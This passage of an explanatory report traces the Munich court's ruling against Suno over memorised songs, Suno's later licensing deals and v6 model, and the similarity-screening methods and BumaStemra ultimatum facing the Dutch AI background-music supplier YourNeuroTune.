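In assessing the purpose of the copying, the judges found that Suno had produced close imitations rather than something new. They also treated the circumvention of the cipher as a sign of bad faith. Suno had argued that American law bans circumvention only of access controls, and that the cipher prevents downloading but not access.

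The nature of the works also counted against Suno, because the outputs drew on the songs' creative elements. The amount used counted against it as well, because Suno had copied complete songs and recognisable versions of them had reached the public.

The last factor was the effect on the market. The judges considered the outputs substitutes for the originals and pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions of well-known songs with Suno. They reasoned that a service with 2.21 million visitors in one month would have a significant effect even if only one in 176 prompts produced a close match. This calculation is weak because it assumes that ordinary visitors prompt Suno the way GEMA did. GEMA cited forum and social media posts to argue that users commonly enter existing lyrics, which Suno denied.

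Suno relied on two American rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges had found training on books to be fair use. The Munich court distinguished both because nobody had shown that the models in those cases produced infringing outputs.

The court's rejection of fair use depended on recognisable outputs from six songs. The judgment is therefore narrower than GEMA's claim that it confirms AI companies need GEMA licences under American law as well. American courts do not have to follow the judgment and will decide the same question themselves in the lawsuits that Universal and Sony are still pursuing against Suno.

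Enforcement is also difficult. The Munich judges noted that under international law, a state can enforce its judgments on another state's territory only if that state agrees. If Suno refused to change its training in the United States, GEMA could seek fines in Germany, but German officials could not enforce the ruling at Suno's servers there without US consent.

### Who is responsible for an output

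Suno argued that GEMA had made the six outputs itself by entering the prompts. It pointed out that its terms of use prohibit entering protected lyrics, and said it had filters to block them and a procedure for removing infringing tracks. GEMA replied that these measures did not exist when it sued.

The court held Suno responsible. Bristows reports that the judges found that Suno's model and the works it had memorised, rather than the prompts, determined the music. EU law largely protects hosting services from liability for what their users upload, but the court refused to treat Suno as one because the tracks were Suno's own content.

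The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that Suno had made the songs "available to the public". That right covers services where people can access a work whenever they choose, and a user who may need 176 attempts to obtain a song doesn't have that kind of access. The court instead found an infringement of the more general right to communicate works to the public. Some summaries, including one by CMS, wrongly report that GEMA won this claim.

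The ruling on outputs applies to Suno alone. GEMA did not sue any of Suno's customers, so the court had no reason to decide whether a business that downloads a track and plays or sells it is also liable. Suno's paid subscriptions, which started at $10 a month for 500 tracks, allow commercial use of the tracks. But Suno can license only what it owns, so a subscription does not give the customer permission from the writers of "Forever Young".

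### The orders against Suno

The court prohibited four things with respect to the six works:

- copying them in the United States to train a music model
- storing them in such a model in Germany
- offering the public in Germany a model that contains them, or a service that uses it
- copying and distributing altered versions of them, as in the outputs GEMA submitted

Filtering out lyrics would not be enough to comply, because the songs would still be in the model and the second order covers storage even if no user ever retrieves them.

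Each future violation can cost Suno up to €250,000. Some headlines featured this figure, but Suno does not already owe it. GEMA can enforce the four prohibitions before the judgment is final if it provides security of €150,000 for each, or €600,000 in total.

Suno must also tell GEMA how often and to what extent it used the works and how much revenue it made from them. This duty goes back to 1 July 2023 for Suno's conduct in Germany and has no starting date for the American training. The court declared Suno liable for damages but did not set an amount, and GEMA will need the revenue figures to calculate one.

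The orders on disclosure and damages cover "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA did not claim disclosure or damages for the two Alphaville songs, probably because the third writer had not signed.

Suno has to pay the costs of the case and €5,049.70, plus interest, for the legal fees GEMA incurred before suing. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the orders in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at Suno's expense.

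### The appeals and the Danish case

OpenAI has appealed to the higher regional court in Munich, where the case was still pending when Suno lost. On 13 August 2026, SKW Schwarz described the Suno judgment as not yet final, and Bristows noted that it could be appealed. Neither reported that Suno had appealed.

Higher courts could still reject the idea that a memorised song is a copy. In both cases the Munich judges declined to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice because they considered it unnecessary, but that court may still address memorisation in the Hungarian publisher's case against Google. The photographer's case against LAION has gone to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could clarify how far the mining exception extends.

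Koda also sued Suno in Denmark in November 2025, alleging that it trained on Danish songs without permission. BumaStemra's guidance treats the case as undecided. The Danish judges must apply the same EU rules on copying and mining as the Munich judges. But they can't use the German rule that allowed GEMA to sue over training in the United States, so Koda would need a different legal basis for any such claim.

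## November 2025 to September 2026: Suno's licences with music companies

During the Munich lawsuit, Suno began signing licences with music companies, starting with Warner Music Group in November 2025. In September 2026 it replaced all its earlier models with v6, which it says it trained partly on licensed music. The partners it named for v6 are music companies rather than collecting societies, so the deals do not clearly cover compositions by BumaStemra's members.

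### From lawsuits to licences

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and a rival generator, Udio, in the United States in June 2024. In the Suno case, they named only 560 recordings as examples because Suno would not tell them what it had trained on. Suno answered that it had used tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included theirs, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

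Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno announced that it would launch licensed models in 2026 and restrict downloads. On 12 August 2026 it signed a deal with BMG, which is both a record company and a music publisher. BMG had never sued Suno, but the agreement also settles Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and compositions, as Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal* explains. The agreement covers future use only for artists and songwriters who choose to take part.

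Believe, a company that distributes music for artists and labels, followed on 8 September. In April it was still blocking the distribution of music made with Suno, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*.

CMS cites a report that Universal and Sony, like Warner, have licensed their catalogues to another AI start-up, Klay Vision. Universal also settled with Udio in October 2025, after which Udio disabled downloads. Udio's users can make music on the platform but cannot take it elsewhere, so a background-music supplier cannot get its music there. Suno rejected that model and kept downloads.

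### The training data for v6

Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026. In an interview in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, chief product officer Jack Brody said that Suno had trained the new models from scratch on licensed music and user data, without any data from Universal or Sony. Suno added that "user data" meant users' preferences, not audio they had uploaded. Suno generates two tracks for each prompt and learns from signals about which one the user prefers.

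Suno seems to have had less licensed training music when v6 launched than its list of partners suggests. According to Axios, Suno trained v6 on Warner music, while music from BMG and from participating Believe artists was still being added. Warner chose which music to provide.

Universal and Sony dispute that v6 is free of unlicensed music. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on such music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The preference data is one possible route. If users were choosing between tracks from the older models, those tracks may have influenced v6 even though Suno left out the original recordings. Suno's terms also allow it to use outputs to improve its models. No court has yet ruled on whether v6 infringes the labels' rights.

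GEMA's evidence in Munich does not resolve the question either, because it came from versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model. A licence does not prevent memorisation, so a model trained on licensed recordings could still reproduce a composition whose writer never agreed to its use.

Suno has added safeguards against this. It blocks prompts that directly ask for a known artist or song. It is also the first customer for Sentinel, a similarity screening system from the lyrics company Musixmatch. Sentinel compares prompts and outputs with existing compositions and lyrics, but can only find matches with works in its database.

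### The Universal and Sony cases

The original case is before Judge F. Dennis Saylor in the federal court in Massachusetts. After Suno had to give the record companies access to its training data, they identified tens of thousands more of their recordings in it. On 18 August 2026 Saylor refused to let them add 61,026 works to the case but suggested a separate lawsuit. He did let them add a claim that Suno had circumvented YouTube's rolling cipher, the protection that also came up in the Munich case.

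Universal and Sony filed the second suit on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the maximum for these recordings is about $9 billion, compared with $84 million for the 560 recordings in the first suit. Courts can award far less, and Suno will owe nothing for the copying if its fair use defence succeeds.

Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube with the download program YT-DLP. Its defences include fair use and the argument that the record companies are misusing their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he had decided on fair use in the first.

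The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Licensing talks between Suno and the two companies have reportedly stalled.

Other rights holders are suing Suno too. The law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts nine music cases against the company in American federal courts: five in California, three in Massachusetts and one in Illinois. The publisher Round Hill Music sued in August 2026, saying that its damages could exceed $1 billion and that it did not intend to settle. The Canadian collecting society SOCAN sued in Canada on 2 September.

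A victory for Suno in Massachusetts would help it defend its training in the United States, but Dutch law governs whether a track played in a Dutch gym infringes the rights in a composition.

### Whose rights the deals cover

If a Dutch songwriter writes a song for a Warner singer, Warner can license the recording to Suno, but permission for the composition may have to come from a publisher, a collecting society or the songwriter.

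The three announced deals differ in the rights they cover. BMG's deal covers recordings and publishing, so it can include both a song's recording and its composition if the people involved have opted in. Believe's deal covers music from participating artists and labels, including those who use its distribution service, TuneCore. A singer who releases a cover through TuneCore can agree to the use of the recording, but not to the use of someone else's composition. Warner owns a publishing business as well as record labels, but Suno did not specify in its announcement of v6 which rights Warner had licensed.

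Even a publisher may be unable to license the whole composition. Co-writers often have different publishers, and a writer or publisher may already have given a collecting society the exclusive right to license AI training. A publisher that had done so could not then grant Suno the same right. GEMA obtained such exclusive rights for the songs in its Munich case. The companies have not made public the contracts that would show whether this affects any songs in the BMG deal.

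In *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), Suno's chief executive names Warner, BMG and Believe among the company's partners but no collecting society. Music Business Worldwide's account of the launch mentions GEMA, Koda and SOCAN only as opponents in court. In November 2026, BumaStemra accused Suno of training on songs without permission, which implies that it had not licensed Suno either.

### What a paying user gets

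Until September 2026, Suno granted commercial rights to songs that users made while they had a paid subscription. Its help page *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* told subscribers they could "monetize the songs however you wish" and gave streaming, films, video games and album sales as examples. The page did not mention background music for businesses, but that wording did not exclude it.

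New terms took effect on 3 September. A subscriber now has to download a song before using it commercially, and Suno limits the number of downloads:

| Plan | Price per month | Downloads | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $8–10 | 20 a month | Yes, once downloaded |
| Premier | $24–30 | 60 a month | Yes, once downloaded |

A Premier subscription includes 10,000 credits a month, enough for 2,000 songs, all of which the subscriber could previously download. At the new limit of 60 downloads a month, a catalogue of 1,000 tracks would take 17 months. But users can buy extra downloads, and Premier subscribers can export work without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing software. Jazz in Europe's *AI in Music* argues that the caps therefore mostly affect casual users and do little to stop the mass exports that Suno says it wants to prevent.

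Suno also assigns to its paying Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output "owned by Suno", according to the terms archived by ConductAtlas. The assignment therefore gives subscribers no rights in a track if Suno has none. Suno does not promise that any copyright exists, and it warns that other rights holders may be entitled to revenue from the distribution of outputs on other platforms.

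PCAM, a British trade body for composers and producers, argues in *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* that the assignment is meaningless in practice because copyright law does not recognise AI-generated works. That is too broad, since copyright can protect music in which a person made enough creative choices. Etienne Valk, a copyright researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says in EenVandaag's *AI-muziek* (2026) that a prompt can be enough. A background-music company can sell a track without copyright, but it may be unable to stop a competitor from copying it.

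Several restrictions do affect resale. Users may not sell remixes of other people's Suno songs, whatever their plan. The new terms, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, also bar users from obtaining a track by recording it as it plays or by stream-ripping it. Suno may watermark files to show the user's plan and whether the download was permitted, and users may not remove the watermark to hide where a track came from.

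Suno's ban on competing with it is the restriction most relevant to a background-music service. The terms in force before September, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, barred users from using outputs "to create a competing product or service". An automated summary by ConductAtlas lists a similar ban in the new terms.

It is debatable whether this ban applies to a company that sells playlists to gyms. Suno sells a tool for making songs, while the company sells finished music. But Suno has advertised its songs as background music for videos, so the two businesses overlap somewhat. Only Suno could enforce the ban, which is in a contract that BumaStemra is not a party to.

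If a rights holder sues a subscriber over a track, the subscriber can recover little from Suno. The terms limit Suno's total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is higher, which comes to $180 for a Premier subscriber paying $30 a month. A Dutch court might not uphold the limit in every situation, but a company that promises its customers freedom from royalty claims should not count on Suno to cover such claims.

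A subscriber has a commercial licence from Suno to use a track, but Suno may or may not have licences for the music on which it trained. YourNeuroTune's statement that it uses only commercially licensed models could therefore refer to either kind of licence.

### Tracks made with retired models

Users can't generate new songs with a retired model. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, songs they already made with it stay unchanged in their libraries, where they can still play and share them. If a user extends an old song or makes a new version of it, Suno uses v6.

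The download limits also apply to old songs. A song from 2025 that a subscriber first downloads after 3 September 2026 counts towards the monthly allowance, but downloading it again does not. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* confirms that songs downloaded by paying subscribers carry commercial rights. For files already downloaded, the earlier rule gave users commercial rights to songs they made during a paid subscription. Subscribing later does not automatically give a user commercial rights to songs made on the free plan.

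Suno has not said that its licences for v6 extend to tracks from earlier models. The Warner and BMG settlements deal with Suno's own past use of those companies' music, and nothing in the announcements shows that they protect Suno's customers. A supplier whose catalogue predates 9 September 2026 is therefore selling music from models that Suno trained on unlicensed songs, even if it has since switched to v6. Not every older track is necessarily an infringement, because most may not resemble any particular song, but the supplier cannot cite the v6 licences as proof that those tracks are lawful.

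### Who receives the money

Suno pays its partners a share of its revenue from v6, and the partners decide how to divide it. Brody declined to disclose the terms to Axios. The sums could be large, since Suno had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February 2026.

Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, called the deal the start of a growing source of income for artists and songwriters, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* was more sceptical. It noted that the labels were being paid at once, while artists had to wait for planned features that did not yet exist. Suno plans to build these features around individual artists, who can choose to take part and be paid for it. Labels may pass on some of the v6 money before those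 features launch, but outsiders cannot check how much.

The American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents session musicians, sued Universal and Warner in New York on 5 June 2026. It accuses both companies of licensing its members' recordings to Udio without paying or crediting the musicians, and accuses Warner of doing the same with Suno. The union says a clause in its collective agreement with the record companies requires payment when a recording is put to a new use.

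Both companies deny that the clause requires payment for AI licences. On 5 August Universal asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the agreement sets no rate for this use, so there is nothing to calculate. The gap in the agreement is real, but under Universal's argument musicians would get nothing from a new kind of licence until the record companies agreed to a rate.

The dispute concerns an American labour contract and gives Dutch composers no claim. However, it shows that a record company and an AI developer can have a valid licence while the people who made the music are still arguing about their share. Valk told EenVandaag that most such deals are not transparent and that individual artists have much less bargaining power than large record companies.

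### A levy on AI services

Valk described a levy as one possible solution. AI services would pay into a common fund, which would be divided among musicians and other creators. Policy advisers have proposed the idea, but it has not become law.

A levy is attractive mainly because musicians would not have to prove which songs a developer had used. Valk pointed out that this is difficult even with Suno, which has admitted to training on nearly all the music it could find online. Musicians whose songs were online can assume that the training data included them, but cannot show how those songs affected the model. A levy would also pay creators who have no record company or publisher to negotiate for them.

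Dividing the fund would be harder than collecting it. Since nobody can reliably trace an output to all the songs that influenced it, the organisation in charge would need a substitute measure, such as how often people stream a song or hear it on the radio. That would favour well-known artists, whether or not their music contributed most to the model.

Creators might also lose control over the use of their work. Under licensing, a songwriter can refuse permission or hold out for a better price. A levy could work more like the fee Sena collects for recordings, where performers receive money but cannot forbid the use. Lawmakers could keep the right to opt out alongside the levy, but would then have to decide whether songwriters who opted out should still receive a share.

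## October 2026: what YourNeuroTune sold and how it checked its tracks

A month before BumaStemra's ultimatum, YourNeuroTune was promoting its service as a lawful way to avoid music fees. In the profile that Brouwers published on 22 October 2026, co-founder Sam Jansen said the company screens its tracks for similarity to existing songs and uses only "models under commercial licence". Screening can catch some copies, but it cannot show whether a model's developer had permission to train on the songs.

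### One catalogue for every gym

YourNeuroTune comes from Brabant, a province in the south of the Netherlands. Its founders started by driving around the country with hardware music players and now run a software platform in four countries. In the autumn of 2026 the company took part in the AI Pitch Competition, a start-up contest with a final in Eindhoven on 12 November.

Boles describes YourNeuroTune's customers as gyms, cafés, hotels and shops. Jansen's account suggests that gyms came first. The company builds one catalogue per sector, starting with fitness, and planned ones for hospitality and retail next. A venue can sign up and start playing music within minutes, without an installer, and the software schedules the tracks. Jansen said that a gym in Riyadh uses the same app as a gym in Rotterdam.

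All gyms share a catalogue, so the company can make a track once and supply it to them all. This keeps the cost per customer low, but a single infringing track could also end up in every gym.

Reports describe the promise about royalties differently. Darroch quotes the term "rights-free music". According to Nieuws.nl's *BumaStemra dreigt met rechtszaak tegen AI-muziekbedrijf* (2026), the company claims that its customers no longer have to pay BumaStemra anything. Boles reports that, according to BumaStemra, YourNeuroTune tells customers the tracks are free of copyright. Brouwers (2026) wrote in *Functioneel, niet uit de hitlijsten*, the Dutch version of the profile, that the music falls entirely outside collecting societies' repertoires.

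These claims differ, because a track outside BumaStemra's repertoire can still have an owner. A track with no copyright of its own can also contain part of a song from the repertoire, and the venue could then owe a fee for that song. The promise to customers therefore depends on how well YourNeuroTune keeps copied material out of its catalogue.

### The price at which a gym saves money

The 400-square-metre gym described earlier pays BumaStemra and Sena a total of €1,239.13 a year. If a subscription replaced both fees, the gym would save money at any price below €103.26 a month. If the gym still had to pay Sena, it would save money only if the subscription cost less than €65.66 a month.

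At a hypothetical price of €50 a month, or €600 a year, the gym would save €639.13 if it no longer owed either organisation anything, but only €187.96 if it still owed Sena.

If the gym kept playing hits in its group classes, it would still owe BumaStemra €408.55 for the studio and would save only the €379.41 it pays for background music. The €600 annual subscription would cost €220.59 more than that saving, so the gym would lose money unless its Sena bill fell by at least as much.

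### Voices, styles and licensed models

Jansen listed several safeguards. YourNeuroTune tells customers that its music is AI-generated. It does not clone the voices of real artists or generate music "in the style of" named artists. It also reviews every track for quality and for lyrics unsuitable for a public space, and discards tracks that fail.

The rules on voices and styles have little to do with copyright in compositions. Valk, the copyright researcher, told EenVandaag that copyright does not protect an artist's style, so anyone may make music that sounds like Taylor Swift. Copyright can protect a recognisable melody or lyric. A voice is personal data, and imitating one can sometimes violate the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Leaving artists' names out of prompts may make close copies less likely, but a model can reproduce a melody even when the prompt names no artist.

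Reviewers who listen to every track would probably recognise the chorus of "Forever Young". They are much less likely to recognise an album track by a little-known Dutch songwriter, whose rights are just as enforceable, so the company depends on its software for such songs.

Jansen's statement about licensed models is harder to interpret. A "commercial licence" could mean permission from the developer to sell the model's output, which comes with a suitable paid subscription. It could also mean permission from rights holders to train the model on their music, which a subscriber cannot get by paying the developer.

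Jansen made the statement directly after describing settlements and licensing deals between major record labels and AI music platforms, which suggests that it referred to training licences. But it would also be true if YourNeuroTune only had a subscription.

The distinction matters because the Munich court ruled against Suno over training and memorisation, and the permission Suno gives its subscribers does not make either lawful. Even if Jansen did mean training licences, Suno's deals may not cover compositions by BumaStemra's members or tracks made with Suno's older models.

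### How similarity screening works

Jansen acknowledged that a newly generated track is not automatically original. Jansen said that YourNeuroTune had developed its own technology to compare the audio and melody of new tracks with "a large catalogue" of protected works and flag possible overlaps for further evaluation. Jansen did not identify the methods in this description, but several established techniques exist for such software.

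The simplest method is audio fingerprinting, which music recognition apps use to identify songs. The software measures which frequencies are loudest at each moment and turns the pattern of peaks into short codes. It then looks for a recording in its database with the same codes in the same order. This works well for finding copies of a recording, even with some background noise. But a generator produces a new recording with different peaks, so a track that reproduces a famous melody can easily pass a fingerprint check.

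Embeddings can find less exact matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a piece of audio. Developers train the network so that related pieces, such as a song and its cover versions, get similar lists. The software calculates an embedding for the new track and measures its distance from the embedding of every song in the database.

In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026), Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues tested a network called CLEWS, which describes each excerpt with 1,024 numbers. To compare two excerpts, they took the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, ignored minus signs and added up the results. They classified a pair of excerpts as a copy if the total was at or below a threshold of 986.4. A higher threshold would catch more copies but also flag more original music.

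How developers train a network determines what its embeddings capture. A general-purpose network may place two tracks close together because both are fast electronic music with a female singer. That is useful for recommending songs, but copyright does not protect those shared features.

A third technique compares melodies directly. The software first has to extract the notes from the audio, which is difficult when several instruments play at once. It can then count how many notes it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one melody into the other. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) uses a simple formula for this:

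similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of notes in the reference melody)

If a 40-note chorus needs six changes to match another, the similarity is 1 − 6/40, or 0.85. Software can make the comparison work in any key by using the intervals between successive notes instead of the notes.

The paper behind that formula compares whole songs, which could hide a short copied passage. If a track borrows only a chorus, the original verses around it lower the score. *MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) instead divides pieces into segments and compares each segment of one piece with each segment of the other. The resulting grid shows where the two pieces match, so a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious passage. This would suit a case like "Mambo No. 5", where the Munich court ruled only on the chorus.

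Lu and colleagues trained and tested their software on variations they had made themselves. They took existing pieces and changed the instruments, split notes, broke up chords or removed minor parts while preserving the melody. Listeners confirmed that the melodies remained similar, and the software was highly accurate. But a generator may alter a melody in ways these variations do not include.

Developers can also combine methods. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) describes MiRA, which looks for copying in AI-generated music with four measures, including one developed to identify cover songs. Combining measures helps only if someone decides how to handle conflicting results. Flagging a track after a single match would raise more false alarms, while requiring all four measures to match would miss more copies.

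### How well such software finds AI-generated copies

Koutsikos and colleagues built one of the largest tests of this problem. They took 1,219 excerpts, each 20 seconds long, from the disputed passages in 70 real plagiarism allegations. They used three generators to make new versions of the excerpts, and changed the pitch or tempo of many originals and versions to make them harder to recognise. The final test contained 350,654 pairs, of which 113,690 counted as copies.

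They compared two ways of using the CLEWS embeddings. One applied the threshold to the total distance. The other was a trained classifier that also looked at 512 of the individual differences, so it could learn which kinds of difference matter. The table gives the share of copies that each method caught:

| Type of copy | Threshold | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording with altered pitch or tempo | 95.2% | 99.3% |
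| Alleged plagiarism by people | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| AI-generated version | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| AI-generated version with altered pitch or tempo | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The threshold was therefore good at finding altered copies of a recording but missed 85% of the AI-generated versions. The classifier found more than half of them, but about a quarter of the pairs it flagged in this category were not copies, compared with 16% for the threshold.

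The results cannot be used directly as an error rate for YourNeuroTune. The researchers could not use Suno because it lacked the type of audio input they needed. They also counted every AI-generated version as a copy because they had made each one from an original, so some of the "missed" copies might not be recognisable to a listener. The plagiarism cases were allegations and may not have been infringements. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend using their software to select tracks for expert review, not to make legal judgments.

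Their threshold would also be wrong for a music supplier. They set it to avoid false accusations, giving more weight to the accuracy of flags than to the number of copies caught. If a supplier checking its own tracks rejects an original by mistake, it can generate another, but a copy that gets through can lead to a lawsuit. The supplier should therefore accept many more false alarms than someone who wants to accuse a songwriter of plagiarism.

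Other researchers have measured how often generators copy. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers publish such measurements for their own systems. It cites Bralios and colleagues (2024), who found that one type of audio model memorises more when trained on less data. They also found that comparing spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time, detected memorisation more reliably than searching with embeddings.

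Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, checked MixAudio, a generator from the South Korean company Neutune (not to be confused with YourNeuroTune). MixAudio produces separate instrument parts from audio examples instead of text prompts. The researchers searched its training data for matches to 994 generated parts and asked listeners to judge the closest ones. Neutune's own detection software, musicDNA, flagged 59 parts. Listeners confirmed only one as a substantial copy of a recording or composition whose rights holder was missing from the system's input records.

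The results depended heavily on the detector. CLAP, a general-purpose embedding model, flagged 31 of the parts generated from training music, and listeners judged all 31 unrelated to the supposed originals. A company could truthfully say that it compares its audio with existing works even if its software mostly detects a shared genre or sound.

The low rate of copying is encouraging, but most of the researchers work for Neutune, which developed both the generator and the best-performing detector. The generator also made no vocals and worked without lyrics, whereas in the Munich case lyrics had triggered the copies. Listeners judged only parts that at least one detector had flagged, so nobody knows how many copies there were that every detector missed. Kim and colleagues point out that an audit that finds no copying has to be interpreted in light of what its method can detect.

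None of these studies measured how often Suno copies existing songs when a user asks for ordinary gym music. YourNeuroTune does not appear to have published a test of its own software. Without knowing the size of its database, its threshold and its error rates, customers cannot tell how much the screening protects them. Boles expects a lawsuit would force the company to explain in court what its checks do.

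### What a threshold can and cannot fix

An example with invented numbers shows why the database matters as much as the software. A supplier generates 1,000 tracks, and 40 of them contain a recognisable part of a protected song. Its database contains the original songs for 30 of those 40 tracks, so its coverage is 75%.

With a strict threshold, the software flags only close matches. It catches 60% of the copies whose originals are in the database and wrongly flags 1.25% of the 960 other tracks. With a looser threshold, it catches 90% of those copies and wrongly flags 10% of the other tracks:

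| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Copies caught | 18 | 27 |
| Copies missed, original in the database | 12 | 3 |
| Copies missed, original not in the database | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 12 | 96 |
| Tracks not flagged | 970 | 877 |
| Copies among the tracks not flagged | 22 | 13 |

Loosening the threshold catches nine more copies, but reviewers have to listen to 123 flagged tracks instead of 30. The software still misses the ten copies whose originals aren't in the database. A supplier that says its software catches 90% of copies might be counting only copies of songs in the database, which in this example would be 27 of 30. Out of all 40 copies, the software catches 67.5%.

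The supplier could compare each track with more songs, but every added song is another chance for a false match. If the software wrongly matches one pair in ten million and the errors are independent, an original track compared with a million songs has about a 10% chance of at least one false match. With ten million songs, the chance rises to 63%. The supplier would then need better software, a stricter threshold or many more reviewers.

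Gaps in the comparison database are a particular problem for a company facing BumaStemra. A database of international hits would include the songs most likely to appear many times in a model's training data, and so perhaps the songs most at risk of memorisation. But BumaStemra also represents tens of thousands of Dutch composers and lyricists, and many of their works are little known. A supplier can reduce the risk for those works only if it has recordings or scores to compare with its tracks.

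The reviewers also need a standard for deciding which flagged tracks to reject. Two dance tracks may share a chord sequence that thousands of songs use, which is not evidence of copying. A short but distinctive melody can be a bigger problem than a long stretch of similar drums. Valk says that the boundary is not always clear and that a judge ultimately has to draw it, so no similarity score corresponds exactly to infringement.

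### Why a clean result cannot show that training was authorised

If software finds no match, the supplier has some evidence that a track does not copy any song in the database. The strength of that evidence depends on the software's error rate for the kind of copying in question. The result does not show whether the developer had permission to use the songs in its training data, because a model trained entirely on unlicensed music can generate a track that resembles none of it.

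A match also doesn't prove that the developer trained on a particular recording. Kim and colleagues note that other tracks in the training data may have the same rhythm, harmony or playing style. A long and distinctive match, as in Munich, is much stronger evidence, but the model could have learned the composition from a cover version.

Researchers are developing separate methods to find out whether a model's training data included a given track. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) describes one that needs no access to the model's internals. In a preliminary analysis, an AI system that can process audio rated how closely generated tracks corresponded to existing ones. The average rating was 6.94 out of 10 for tracks from the training data, only moderately higher than for tracks outside it. Generated music can resemble a track simply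 because the prompt describes the same kind of music.

Other methods estimate how much each training track influenced an output. Kim and colleagues consider these estimates too unreliable to decide who should be paid. Checking an estimate properly would require retraining the model without that track, which is rarely feasible at scale.

Even conclusive proof that a developer used a song would not show whether it had permission, which depends on its contracts with rights holders and on legal exceptions. Neutune says it licensed MixAudio's training music for both training and commercial use, and MixAudio records which audio it uses for each new part. A generator that works from text prompts has no audio inputs to record. YourNeuroTune could still document which model made each track and when, so that a customer or court could check which of the developer's licences applied at the time.

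## November 2026: the ultimatum to YourNeuroTune

BumaStemra gave YourNeuroTune little more than a day to stop selling its AI-generated music. The deadline passed at noon on 25 November. A day later, YourNeuroTune was still selling it and BumaStemra had not filed a lawsuit. BumaStemra has published little evidence for most of its allegations, and its income from venues up to the end of 2025 does not show the damage it describes.

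### 24 to 26 November

BumaStemra sent the ultimatum on Tuesday 24 November, according to Boles. Darroch reported it just after nine that morning, quoting what BumaStemra's commercial director, Michiel Laan, had told Nieuwsuur, a current affairs programme on Dutch public television. YourNeuroTune then had about 27 hours until the deadline.

Reports differ on what BumaStemra demanded. Darroch wrote that the owners had to stop trading, while Boles wrote that they had to stop supplying music made with Suno. According to Nieuws.nl, the company had to confirm that it would stop supplying music from a model trained on creators' work without permission.

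If the demand covered only Suno, YourNeuroTune could have switched to another generator. Under the version in Nieuws.nl, it could have switched only to a generator whose developer had permission to train on the music. This version fits best with BumaStemra's statement that it opposes only the use of creators' work without permission or payment, not AI itself.

YourNeuroTune did not address the allegations. Boles reports that the company told Nieuwsuur it had noted the ultimatum and would give a substantive answer only if it was sued. In Darroch's version, it would wait for the outcome of any legal action before commenting, which could take years. The silence is little indication of who is right, since a company expecting a lawsuit has good reason not to argue its case in the press.

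Some references to BumaStemra reportedly disappeared from YourNeuroTune's website after the ultimatum. Boles does not quote the missing text, so it is unclear whether the company withdrew its promise about fees or only removed the name of an organisation threatening to sue. BumaStemra believed the company was still supplying the music.

BumaStemra has not publicly explained why it set such a short deadline. Boles suggests it did so because it could lose venues as customers long before a court ruled. The time of year may also have mattered, since BumaStemra collects most of its fees at the beginning of the year, and in late November a venue may be deciding whether it still needs a licence for the next year.

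### Has BumaStemra sued?

According to some reports, BumaStemra has sued YourNeuroTune. The web address of IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company That Told Businesses They No Longer Need to Pay* (2026) contains the word "sues", and the article's summary uses the phrase "is suing". But the photo caption describes a demand to stop or face a lawsuit. The article appeared almost four hours after the deadline, so the timing alone does not rule out a lawsuit.

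On 26 November 3voor12, the music platform of the public broadcaster VPRO, announced a podcast episode about the dispute. *De Machine #297* (2026), the announcement, states that BumaStemra "begint een rechtszaak" (is starting a lawsuit). It does not mention a summons, the document that starts a Dutch civil case, and the phrase could also mean that BumaStemra was planning to sue.

Other Dutch reports describe only a threat to sue. The public broadcaster NOS used the phrase "dreigt met rechtszaak" (threatens a lawsuit) in its headline, which the news aggregator Drimble reproduced in *BumaStemra gaat strijd aan met AI-muziek en dreigt met rechtszaak* (2026). Nieuws.nl used almost the same phrase.

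Boles most directly addressed whether a lawsuit had been filed, writing on the evening of 26 November that none had been "as of the latest reporting". That wording suggests Boles relied on other news reports rather than asking a court or the parties. BumaStemra had not said which court it would use or what it would claim.

There appear to be no reports of a summons, a settlement or a withdrawal between then and 6 December. On 29 November EenVandaag reported that several lawsuits against AI companies were under way in Europe, but gave GEMA's case against OpenAI as its example.

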